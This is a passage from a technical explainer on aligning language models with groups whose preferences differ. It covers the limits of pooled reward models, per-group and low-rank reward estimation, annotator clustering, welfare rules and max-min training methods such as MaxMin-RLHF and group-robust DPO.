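where $z$ runs over the possible outcomes of a comparison. For one pair of responses, this is simply the difference between the two groups' chances of preferring A. It is 0.95 in the 60–40 example.

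They assume that rewards are linear, $r(x,y) = \phi^\top \psi(x,y)$, with feature vectors $\psi$ no longer than $D$. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the pooled model and $\phi_u$ those of group $u$. Lemma 1 states that

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}, \qquad \varepsilon = \mathrm{TV}(P_u,P_j) - \max_{k \ne u} \mathrm{TV}(P_k,P_j) > 0,$$

for a suitable comparison group $j$. The proof first shows that the pooled preferences lie at least $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ from group $u$'s. Since a small change in the parameters can change the preference probabilities only slightly, the parameters must also differ.

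Theorem 1 carries this over to the trained policy. As before, $F_u$ is group $u$'s expected reward minus the KL penalty. Let $\pi_u$ be the policy that maximises it and $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ the policy trained on the pooled reward. The alignment gap is what the group loses, and the stated bound is

$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{pool}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

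Here $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and the constant $L_\pi$ limits how fast log-probabilities can change. The bound rises as the group shrinks, but not by much. Shrinking the group from half the population to one eleventh raises $1-\eta_u$ from 0.5 to 0.91.

The condition $\varepsilon > 0$ means the theorem covers group $u$ only if it is further from group $j$ than any other group is. With two groups, any difference between them is enough. But suppose three groups prefer A to B with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% group is not the furthest from either of the others, so the theorem provides no bound for it, even if the 90% group supplies most of the data. If the 90% group were split into two identical groups, neither would have a guarantee, because they would tie for furthest. The appendix assumes a unique furthest group and calls it the minority,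 whatever its size.

Chakraborty and colleagues corrected their proof of Lemma 1 after Rui Yang and Han Zhao found a bug in an earlier version. The corrected proof works if the pooled average follows the Bradley–Terry model. This always holds for a single pair of responses, but Shirali and colleagues showed that it can fail with more than two.

A mistake remains in the proof of Theorem 1, which bounds the alignment gap by a constant times the square of the parameter gap, $\|\phi^* - \phi_u\|^2$. Substituting Lemma 1 should therefore give $\varepsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2/16D^2$, but the appendix squares only the denominator. Since $\varepsilon$ and $1-\eta_u$ are both at most 1, leaving them unsquared makes the published bound stronger than the proof supports. For a 10% group with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the numerator should be about 0.03 instead of 0.18. The proof also omits a square on $L_\pi$, the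 reciprocal of the smallest probability that the policy gives any response. For a language model that probability is tiny, so either version of the bound is close to zero.

The conclusion that the group loses something does not depend on these constants. Substituting the exact solution for $\pi_u$ into the objective gives

$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{pool}}) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pool}} \,\|\, \pi_u),$$

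which is positive whenever the two policies differ. In the 60–40 example, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that produces both responses equally often, the gap is about 0.65 for the larger group and 5.0 for the smaller one.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, though, because the theorem compares the pooled policy with one tailored to a single group. Any policy that serves two different groups, including the max-min policy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose instead, must do worse than the tailored policy for at least one of them. The theorem doesn't address how a policy divides the losses between groups, which is the useful question.

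### What experiments show

To measure the effect on reward accuracy, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One group preferred responses that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences.

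| Group ratio in training | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.704 | 0.668 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.488 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.452 | 0.724 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.420 | 0.716 | 0.568 |

Most of the damage occurs as soon as one group outnumbers the other. At 2:1 the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. The majority gains much less than the minority loses.

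The overall figures average the two group accuracies with equal weight at every ratio. A developer would more often test on data with the same mixture as the training set. At 10:1, accuracy on such data would be about 0.69, almost the same as the 0.686 at 1:1, so the developer would not see that the model had failed the minority.

In a smaller experiment, the team trained GPT-2 on film reviews. An automatic classifier labelled 80% of the comparisons by positive sentiment, and a length rule labelled the other 20% by brevity. The resulting policy wrote positive but long-winded text. Averaging alone should have a milder effect. If each group judges only by its own criterion and chooses at random when two responses tie on it, the shorter of two equally positive responses should win 60% of the time, so the pooled reward should still slightly favour brevity.

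Siththaranjan and colleagues used data from human raters, but the hidden context was the raters' instructions rather than their own values. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The team tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

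They then fitted models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward, and calculated $r^2$, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between the means. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer can use such a drop as a warning even without knowing which instructions each rater followed. The drop doesn't identify the cause, because indifferent annotators and evenly matched opposing groups can both produce 50–50 splits. Another version of the method, which scores each response by a value near the bottom of its predicted reward range, cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary pooled model.

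*Whose Gold?* (2026) directly compares two pools of human annotators using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. The two pools disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but ranked the six models identically. The rankings matched partly because there were only six models; a disturbance of the same size would change a ten-model ranking with probability 0.86. The study did not compare reward models trained on each pool, so it does not repeat the GPT-4 experiment with people.

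Few datasets would allow that test. In PRISM, a large collection of conversations with participants from many countries, no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 provides only combined scores, without annotator identities.

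## Learning a separate reward for each group

Developers can fit separate rewards only if the data show which comparisons came from the same person or group, so they have to decide what to record before collecting it. At minimum, they need an anonymous annotator ID on every comparison, which lets them look for groups later. They can also record each annotator's group directly, such as profession, native language or type of customer. This makes the fitting easier, and each reward then corresponds to a known group.

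Zhong and colleagues assume that groups are recorded and have lasting preferences. A group may be a single person. But the group label has to reflect preferences. If nurses disagree about how blunt an answer should be, a reward fitted to "nurses" still pools conflicting preferences.

### Groups recorded in advance

The simplest procedure is to fit one Bradley–Terry model to each group's comparisons. This takes a lot of data, because a reward with $d$ features has $d$ weights to estimate for every group. Zhong and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that all the groups' rewards combine the same few ingredients:

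$$r_g(x,y) = \theta_g^\top \psi(x,y), \qquad \theta_g = U a_g.$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a feature vector from a pretrained language model, $U$ is a $d \times k$ matrix shared by all groups, and $a_g$ holds the $k$ coefficients of group $g$. The columns of $U$ might capture considerations such as length or technical detail, which each group weights differently. They need not be interpretable, because rotating $U$ and adjusting the coefficients to match leaves every reward unchanged.

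The developer then chooses $U$ and all the $a_g$ together to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over the whole dataset. Every group's comparisons help estimate $U$, while each group keeps its own coefficients. Finally, the developer puts a confidence set around each $\theta_g$, to use later when choosing a policy pessimistically.

Liu and colleagues' statistical survey of RLHF lists 4,096 features for the language models LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B. With 500 groups, fitting each group separately would mean estimating about two million weights, compared with about 18,400 for joint fitting with $k = 4$.

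Theorem 3.3 of Zhong and colleagues bounds the error that remains. With $G$ groups and $n$ comparisons from each, it states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta_g - \theta_g\|_{\Sigma_g} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(k^2 + \frac{d k^2 \log d}{G} + \log\frac{G}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward gaps over the pairs that group $g$ judged. The symbol $\lesssim$ means the bound holds up to a constant. The middle term on the right comes from learning the shared matrix and shrinks as more groups contribute. If each group's reward were fitted separately, the whole bracket would be about $d$.

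In the example, $k^2$ is 16, the middle term is about 1,090, and the last term is about 9 for $\delta = 0.05$. The total is roughly 1,100, compared with 4,096 for separate fitting. Ignoring constants, joint fitting roughly halves the error bound.

The saving depends heavily on the number of groups. With the same features and rank, joint fitting is better by the formula only above about 134 groups, so treating each of InstructGPT's 40 labellers as a separate group would not be enough. With ten groups, the middle term alone is about 54,500. The bound may be loose, since joint fitting beat separate fitting in Zhong and colleagues' 24-group simulation, where the formula predicts the opposite.

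The theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d + \log(G/\delta)$. In the example, each group must supply well over 4,096 comparisons, for a total of more than two million. If the groups supply different numbers of comparisons, $n$ is the smallest of those numbers. The theorem therefore guarantees better estimates for groups that already have a lot of data, but it guarantees nothing for a group with only a few dozen comparisons.

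A further assumption, diversity, requires the groups' coefficients to cover all $k$ directions reasonably evenly. Suppose 499 groups care only about accuracy and one cares only about brevity. The brevity direction has 1/499 of the weight of the accuracy direction, which violates the assumption in practice. The other groups' data contain almost no information about brevity, so the brevity group gains little from joint fitting. If the developer also sets $k = 1$, the fitted model will represent that group as nearly indifferent to everything.

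The feature assumption requires the pairs to vary in every feature direction. For example, if the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons cannot show how much anyone values politeness.

### Treating each annotator as a group

If developers have annotator IDs but no recorded groups, they can learn a separate reward function for each annotator. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, jointly fit a function that compresses the $d$ features to $k$ and a set of $k$ coefficients for each annotator. To add a new person, they freeze the function and estimate only that person's coefficients.

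If the compression is linear, their error bound has the same leading terms as Zhong and colleagues' bound, up to logarithmic factors. It relies on similar diversity assumptions and on a concentration condition that requires roughly $d$ comparisons. Park and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is now the number of comparisons per person. Data from other people can help estimate the shared function, but each person's coefficients must still be estimated from that person's own comparisons.

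Annotators' recorded traits can partly replace their individual histories. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, describe each annotator by a vector $z$ of traits such as age and education, and set

$$r(z,x,y) = z^\top \Theta\, \psi(x,y),$$

where the matrix $\Theta$ has low rank. If $z$ only indicates which group a person belongs to, this is Zhong and colleagues' model. With 20 traits and 4,096 features, an unrestricted matrix has 81,920 entries, and a matrix of rank 4 needs only about 16,400 parameters.

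Rank 1 would be too restrictive for most purposes because everyone would have the same scores, multiplied by a number that depends on their traits. Some people could choose more consistently than others or have the reverse ranking, but they could not weigh length against accuracy differently.

The model also helps if the annotators are not typical of the users. Lee and colleagues give the example of training a system for preschool children on comparisons from college students. If the data include enough variation in age and education, a developer can average the fitted rewards over the traits of the expected users. But the model assigns the same reward to two people with the same recorded traits, even if they disagree strongly.

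Low-rank fitting is also non-convex, so gradient descent can settle on a poor solution. Lee and colleagues' error bound requires a starting estimate already close to the true matrix. They suggest starting from the unrestricted fit, which is close enough when the sample is large. This weakens the case for the method when data are scarce, because the starting estimate may need the extra data that the low-rank model was meant to make unnecessary.

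The estimation method reportedly has smaller losses than existing methods on PersonalLLM, a benchmark whose preferences come from a varied set of reward models. This result supports the method but doesn't show how well people's traits predict their preferences.

### Inferring a few groups

A separate reward for everyone may be more than the data can support. The alternative is to look for a few groups whose members choose alike. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and fitting the groups' rewards:

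1. Choose the number of groups and start with one pretrained reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability that each model gives to all of that person's choices, and assign the person to the model with the highest probability.
3. Refit each model to the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The probabilities multiply across a person's choices, so small differences between models compound quickly. If one model gives each choice a probability of 0.7 and the other gives 0.5, ten choices favour the first model by about 29 to 1. The algorithm puts each person entirely in one group, whereas standard expectation-maximisation assigns fractional memberships. It can also stop at a poor grouping, so running it from several starting points is worthwhile.

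Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. Each dataset had 60 training users, 30 from each of two groups with different instructions. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had clustered every user correctly. The test was easy because the groups were equal in size, their instructions differed sharply, and the researchers set the algorithm to find exactly two groups. Real annotators may differ by degrees and not form clear groups.

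Park and colleagues also assign each person to the best-fitting reward, but they first learn the compressed features from everyone. Their Theorem 3.4 describes how the number of groups affects the result. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the average person's loss compared with a tailored policy is at most of the order

$$\left(\frac{k\,G \log(n/k)}{n} + \Delta^2\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average discrepancy between a person's preferences and those of their assigned group. The discrepancy is the largest difference in average log-likelihood between the two, over all allowed reward functions. More groups make $\Delta$ smaller but the first term larger.

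The first term depends on the number of comparisons per person, so recruiting more annotators does not reduce it. Because of the fourth root, if $\Delta$ is negligible, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons from each person, compared with four times for individual rewards. This slow rate comes partly from the proof, which has to allow for every possible assignment of people to groups, so the algorithm may do better in practice.

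### When the groups cannot be recovered

If each person supplies only one comparison, the data reveal little more than the pooled average, in which evenly matched opposing groups look like indifferent annotators. A second comparison would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm tastes would make the same choice again. (A developer who trusts the Bradley–Terry formula within each group might extract more from many different pairs, but would be relying on small deviations that a badly specified reward could also cause.)

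Two comparisons per person can still be too few. Suppose people in two populations repeatedly choose between a long answer and a short one.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or equal group | 50% of people, choose long 70% of the time | 80% of people, choose long 60% of the time |
| Other group | 50% of people, choose long 30% of the time | 20% of people, choose long 10% of the time |
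| Long answers chosen overall | 50% | 50% |
| People who choose long twice out of two | 29% | 29% |
| People who choose long exactly twice out of three | 31.5% | 35.1% |

When each person makes only two comparisons, the two populations produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell whether people are evenly divided or a minority strongly prefers short answers. A third comparison per person makes it possible to tell, but it would take roughly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

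A clustering algorithm will return groups even when none exist. Suppose nobody has any preference between long and short answers, and each person decides five comparisons by tossing a coin. If we then group people by which kind of answer they chose more often, chance alone produces two convincing-looking groups, one that chose long answers 69% of the time and another that chose them 31% of the time.

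The remedy is to assign people to groups using some of their comparisons and test the rewards on the rest. The coin-tossers' groups would both fall back to 50%. Where the groups are real, the same test shows whether each person has supplied enough data. If the true rates are 70% and 30%, about 16% of people end up in the wrong group when assigned by five comparisons, and about 5% when assigned by fifteen.

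Some groups differ only on rare prompts. If two equal groups disagree on 1% of prompts, about 37% of people with 100 comparisons will never have judged one of those prompts. The algorithm may then divide people by a more common difference, such as a taste for long answers. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this, since perfect rewards for both groups would raise it by at most half a percentage point. Theorem 3.3 does not rule out large errors on rare prompts either, because it averages the error over the pairs in the data. Developers who suspect such a division should show those prompts to every annotator and report accuracy on them separately.

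The number of groups can also be wrong. If there are too few, the algorithm merges people who disagree, and none of the rewards will fit some annotators' held-out choices well. If there are too many, it splits people who agree, so held-out accuracy stops improving and people move between groups from one run to the next. A small minority is especially easy to miss because the algorithm maximises total fit, which may increase more from splitting a large group over a minor difference than from giving the minority its own reward. No later rule for combining rewards can protect a group that the clustering has merged into another.

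### A test with real annotators

The evidence from real annotators is much weaker than the GPT-4 result. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which workers with recorded IDs compared summaries of Reddit posts. Forty workers appeared in both the training and test splits, and the team compared reward models using 21 of them. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo jointly with a 16-number vector for each worker, split the workers into two groups by vector similarity, and trained a reward model for each group.

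| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| One model for all 21 workers | 52.1% |
| First group's model | 53.2% |
| Second group's model | 52.7% |

The gains are about one percentage point or less, and Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary and give no error bars. All three models are barely more accurate than chance, so the experiment provides little evidence of what grouping would add to a competent reward model. The researchers also don't report the single model's accuracy on each group.

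The groups may be noise. When the team used vectors of eight numbers, the two most similar workers had a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction). But if the vectors were random, about one of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 workers would exceed 0.80. With 16 numbers, the highest similarity they report is 0.45, between a different pair of workers. A useful control would be to divide the same workers at random, train a reward model for each group, and compare these models with the ones trained on the similarity-based groups.

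## Combining the groups' rewards and training for the worst-off group

Once each group has its own reward function, a developer who wants a single policy needs a rule for weighing one group's reward against another's. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. The standard rules often lead to different policies, and all of them depend on properties of the rewards that cannot be inferred from preference comparisons.

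### Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare

Let $V_g(\pi)$ be group $g$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$, and let $G$ be the number of groups. Zhong and colleagues take their rules from the isoelastic family of welfare functions,

$$W_\alpha(\pi) = \Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} V_g(\pi)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \le 1,\; \alpha \ne 0,$$

which requires positive values. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives utilitarian welfare, the plain average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest value matters, and the result is egalitarian welfare.

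Suppose one policy gives two groups values of 9 and 1, and another gives each group 4. The unequal policy scores higher under utilitarian welfare (5 to 4), but the equal policy scores higher under Nash welfare (4 to 3) and egalitarian welfare (4 to 1). The ranking switches at $\alpha = \tfrac12$, where both policies score 4.

The formula gives every group equal weight, whatever its size, which Zhong and colleagues describe as a normative choice. A developer who wants every person to count equally would weight each group by its size.

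In Zhong and colleagues' example from the first section, two halves of a population have opposite favourites.

| Response | First half | Second half | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average rewards tie, just as the pooled comparisons do, so B has no advantage under utilitarian welfare either. Among single responses, B has the highest Nash welfare and the highest egalitarian welfare.

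If B's reward is lowered to 0.4 for everyone, B is still the egalitarian choice among single responses. But a policy that picks A or C by coin toss gives each half of the population 0.5 on average, so it has higher egalitarian welfare than always choosing B. Some people would object because every toss leaves half the population with nothing. That may be tolerable over thousands of prompts, where each half gets its preferred response about half the time, but less so for a question that comes up once.

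Zhong and colleagues restrict their reward-based method to deterministic policies, which rules out choosing randomly between A and C on any one prompt. But they average each group's reward over prompts, so a deterministic policy can get a similar result by answering A to some prompts and C to others.

### Zero points and scales

When B's reward is 0.4, Nash welfare over single responses also chooses B, whose score is 0.4, against 0 for A and C. Adding 10 to every reward changes no comparison, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences. But A and C now each have a Nash welfare of $\sqrt{11 \times 10} \approx 10.49$, above B's 10.4, so the rule switches to one of them.

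The switch occurs once the added constant $c$ exceeds 0.8. When $c$ is large, the geometric mean of $c+1$ and $c$ is close to $c + \tfrac12$, so Nash welfare is nearly the same as the average, and A has a higher average than B.

Nash welfare needs positive values, but fitted rewards can be negative. To make them positive, Zhong and colleagues add a constant that exceeds an upper bound on the size of any reward, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different best policy. A larger constant moves Nash welfare closer to the utilitarian average, so a developer who sets a generous bound to be safe will shift the rule in that direction, perhaps without noticing.

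Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards does not change which policy maximizes egalitarian welfare. But comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant, which can differ between groups. Suppose the second half's rewards, with B at 0.4, come out 1 higher, at 1, 1.4 and 2. The first half's expected reward then never exceeds the second half's under any policy, so maximizing egalitarian welfare chooses A, the first half's favourite.

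The scale of the rewards causes a similar problem. If we instead double the second half's rewards, the average for C rises to 1 and C becomes the best answer under utilitarian welfare. But under egalitarian welfare, the best random policy now answers A two thirds of the time, because the second half needs its favourite less often to reach the same expected reward as the first half. The best policy under Nash welfare stays the same, since doubling one group's rewards multiplies every policy's score by $\sqrt2$.

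| Rule | Can adding a constant to one group's rewards change the choice? | Can rescaling one group's rewards change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Yes | Yes |

The Bradley–Terry formula does not put different groups' rewards on a common scale, because its rewards measure how consistently annotators choose. A group of careful annotators will have larger fitted rewards than a group of careless ones, even if both groups care equally about the outcome.

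The Nash bargaining rule, which Zhong and colleagues mention as an alternative, uses a meaningful baseline as each group's zero point. It maximises the geometric mean of the groups' gains over that baseline and considers only policies that put every group above it. Adding a constant to a group's rewards then has no effect, and rescaling them still has none. The reference model is a natural baseline. If it produces A, B and C equally often, each half starts at about 0.47 when B is worth 0.4. No single response puts both halves above that, so a policy must randomise to qualify, and the rule selects the coin toss. However, the reference model may already favour one group, and the rule would then treat that advantage as a fair starting point.

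### Axioms for a combined reward

Another approach uses only each group's ranking, so it doesn't have to compare units of reward across groups. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) ask which properties, or axioms, a combined reward should have. Pareto optimality requires the combined reward to rank one response above another if everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the combined reward to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can represent it.

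They assume that each voter's reward and the combined reward are weighted sums of known features. Their main result is that fitting the combined reward by minimising a convex loss, as Bradley–Terry does, can violate both axioms, even when the data include every voter's complete ranking and compare each pair equally often.

An example based on their construction shows how. Suppose responses differ in detail and warmth, each measured from a typical level. Two thirds of annotators give detail a weight of 0.25 and warmth a weight of 1. The other third give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0.

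| Response | Detail | Warmth | Majority's reward | Minority's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 1.475 | −1.9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −1 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 1.225 | −0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, the majority because it is slightly warmer and the minority because it is slightly less detailed. But if all annotators choose according to these rewards, the Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.42 and warmth about 0.08, so it scores C′ below C. A and B differ only in detail, and two thirds of annotators prefer A, so matching that split requires a large positive weight on detail. Detail then explains most of what the model can fit in the annotators' choices, which leaves warmth with a small weight.

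The reward violates unanimity here because it is linear. A Bradley–Terry model that can give each response any score follows the Borda ranking, which respects unanimous preferences. Such a model can still violate majority consistency, as in the earlier example of five annotators. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a further 2026 proof that an optimally trained linear reward can contradict a unanimous preference.

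Replacing individual labels with the majority's choice restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on which response wins each pair satisfies Pareto optimality. Because such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, it may override a unanimous preference when no linear reward fits all the majorities.

Their own rule satisfies both axioms. It gives each response a Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats by majority. It then ranks first the highest-scoring response that some linear reward can put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and fills the remaining places the same way. A small linear program can check each candidate. If most voters rank a response first, the rule does too, and moving the winner up in a voter's ranking never makes it lose.

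A developer could run this rule on rankings taken from the learned group rewards, treating each group as a voter. But its guarantees concern consensus and majorities, and do little to protect a minority. In the detail example, the rule ranks A first, even though A is the minority's least favourite response. In the A, B, C example, every pair ties and no preference is unanimous, so neither axiom gives a reason to choose the compromise.

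### The max-min training loop

Chakraborty and colleagues use egalitarian welfare with a KL penalty. After learning the group rewards by clustering annotators, their algorithm, MaxMin-RLHF, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate every group's value under the current policy.
2. Pick the group with the lowest value.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, subject to the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy moves in one step.

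With the two opposed halves, the algorithm makes A more likely while the first half is behind, then C more likely once the second half falls behind. It ends up swinging around an even split, and the swings stay small if the steps are small. Chakraborty and colleagues do not prove that the algorithm converges.

They tested it on the earlier GPT-2 film reviews, with the same 80:20 split between the group preferring positive sentiment and the group preferring brevity. Unlike the single-reward policy, the max-min policy wrote text that was both positive and short. This shows that the loop can recover a goal that was lost when the groups' preferences were pooled. The experiment is a weak test of compromise, though, because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

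The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and three pairs of simulated groups with opposing instructions, labelled P1 to P3. GPT-4 acted as the annotators and also judged the trained models on 50 prompts. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, following one group's instructions, preferred the trained model to the original Tulu2-7B.

| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
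|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with a single reward trained at 10:1, without lowering the majority's win rate. But a win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 15-point gain on P1 is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The minority's win rate rose on all three pairs, and the gains together come to about two standard errors.

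The comparison also changes both the training method and the balance of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the max-min rewards from evenly split groups, while the baseline used a 10:1 split. The 1:1 baseline is a fairer comparison, and max-min training's average gain over it is about 3 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the improvement over the 10:1 model may come from balancing the data, which a developer who knows the groups could do without max-min training.

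Win rates above 50% for both groups also do not show that the model found a compromise. Each group compared the trained model with the original, and training may have improved the answers in ways both groups liked.

### Reweighting groups without a reward model

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which more often stands for an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimisation.) Group $g$'s DPO loss is

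$$L_g(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_g \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right),$$

where the average runs over that group's comparisons. The loss is small when the policy has raised the probability of the responses the group prefers relative to those it rejects. The method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-group loss:

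$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_{w} \sum_g w_g L_g(\pi),$$

where the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weights that maximise the sum always go to the groups with the highest loss.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset and note its group $g$.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on it and multiply $w_g$ by $\exp(s N \ell / N_g)$, where $s$ is a step size, $N$ is the size of the dataset and $N_g$ is the number of comparisons from the group. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
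3. Take a gradient step on the policy, multiplied by $N w_g / N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups. A group with a fifth of the data comes up in a fifth of the draws, but each of its comparisons counts five times. The weights also depend on accumulated loss, so if one group's average loss stays 0.1 above another's and $s = 0.01$, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,000 steps.

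Unlike Chakraborty and colleagues, Ramesh and colleagues prove convergence. They show that after $T$ steps, the expected worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times $T^{-1/2}$, so halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. The proof requires the loss to be non-negative, bounded, convex in the parameters and limited in how fast it can change, and the parameters to stay within a bounded convex set. These conditions hold when developers train only a language model's last layer, but not when they train the whole network. The theorem applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, while the published algorithm returns the final ones. It covers only the fit to the collected comparisons, not how well a policy does on new data.

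A more important difference from MaxMin-RLHF is that Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. They prove that the ideal solution to the max-min problem then gives each group the policy it would have received on its own. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the groups no longer compete. The reweighting helps when a limited model learns some groups' preferences less well than others', but it doesn't produce a compromise for people who must share one answer. A developer could keep the loss and leave the group labels out of the prompt, but the ideal solution would then be different.

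Their main test used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and the language model Gemma-2B. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions each. For each country, they treated the most common answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. They used a variant of the method with a squared loss instead of a logistic one. Over five runs, it lowered the worst country's loss, raised the worst country's accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries, compared with ordinary training. Weights rose only for the two countries on which the model had started out worst. Ramesh and colleagues say the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

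### Mixing policies that already exist

Max-min training by reinforcement learning is expensive, and changing the welfare function means training again. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start instead from one trained policy $\pi_g$ for each group, all with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective makes each policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_g/\beta}$. Maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with weights $w_g$ that add up to 1, therefore gives

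$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_g \pi_g(y \mid x)^{w_g},$$

a weighted geometric mean of the groups' policies. The max-min solution has the same form, so the only thing left to find is one weight per group. The algorithm samples responses from the reference model, calculates how the weights affect the mixture's normalising constant, and adjusts the weights to make that constant small.

For the two opposed halves with B at 0.4, a reference model that produces all three responses equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$, the best weights are equal. The mixture produces A and C 42% of the time each and B 16%. This is close to the coin toss between A and C, and the KL penalty accounts for the B answers.

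Wang and colleagues also set the zero point of each group's reward by subtracting the constant $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{r_g/\beta}$, which makes the objective for group $g$ equal to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_g)$. This is the negative of the alignment gap from the earlier discussion of pooled rewards, so the method minimises the largest loss that any group suffers compared with its own tailored policy $\pi_g$. Adding a constant to one group's rewards no longer affects the result, but rescaling them still does.

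In the reported tests on language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the method's results were similar to or better than those of MaxMin-RLHF, with much less computation. The savings are greatest when the group policies already exist, because otherwise one must be trained for each group. Running the mixture also requires running every group's policy. Language models generate text one word at a time, and normalising the product at each word only approximates the formula for whole responses.

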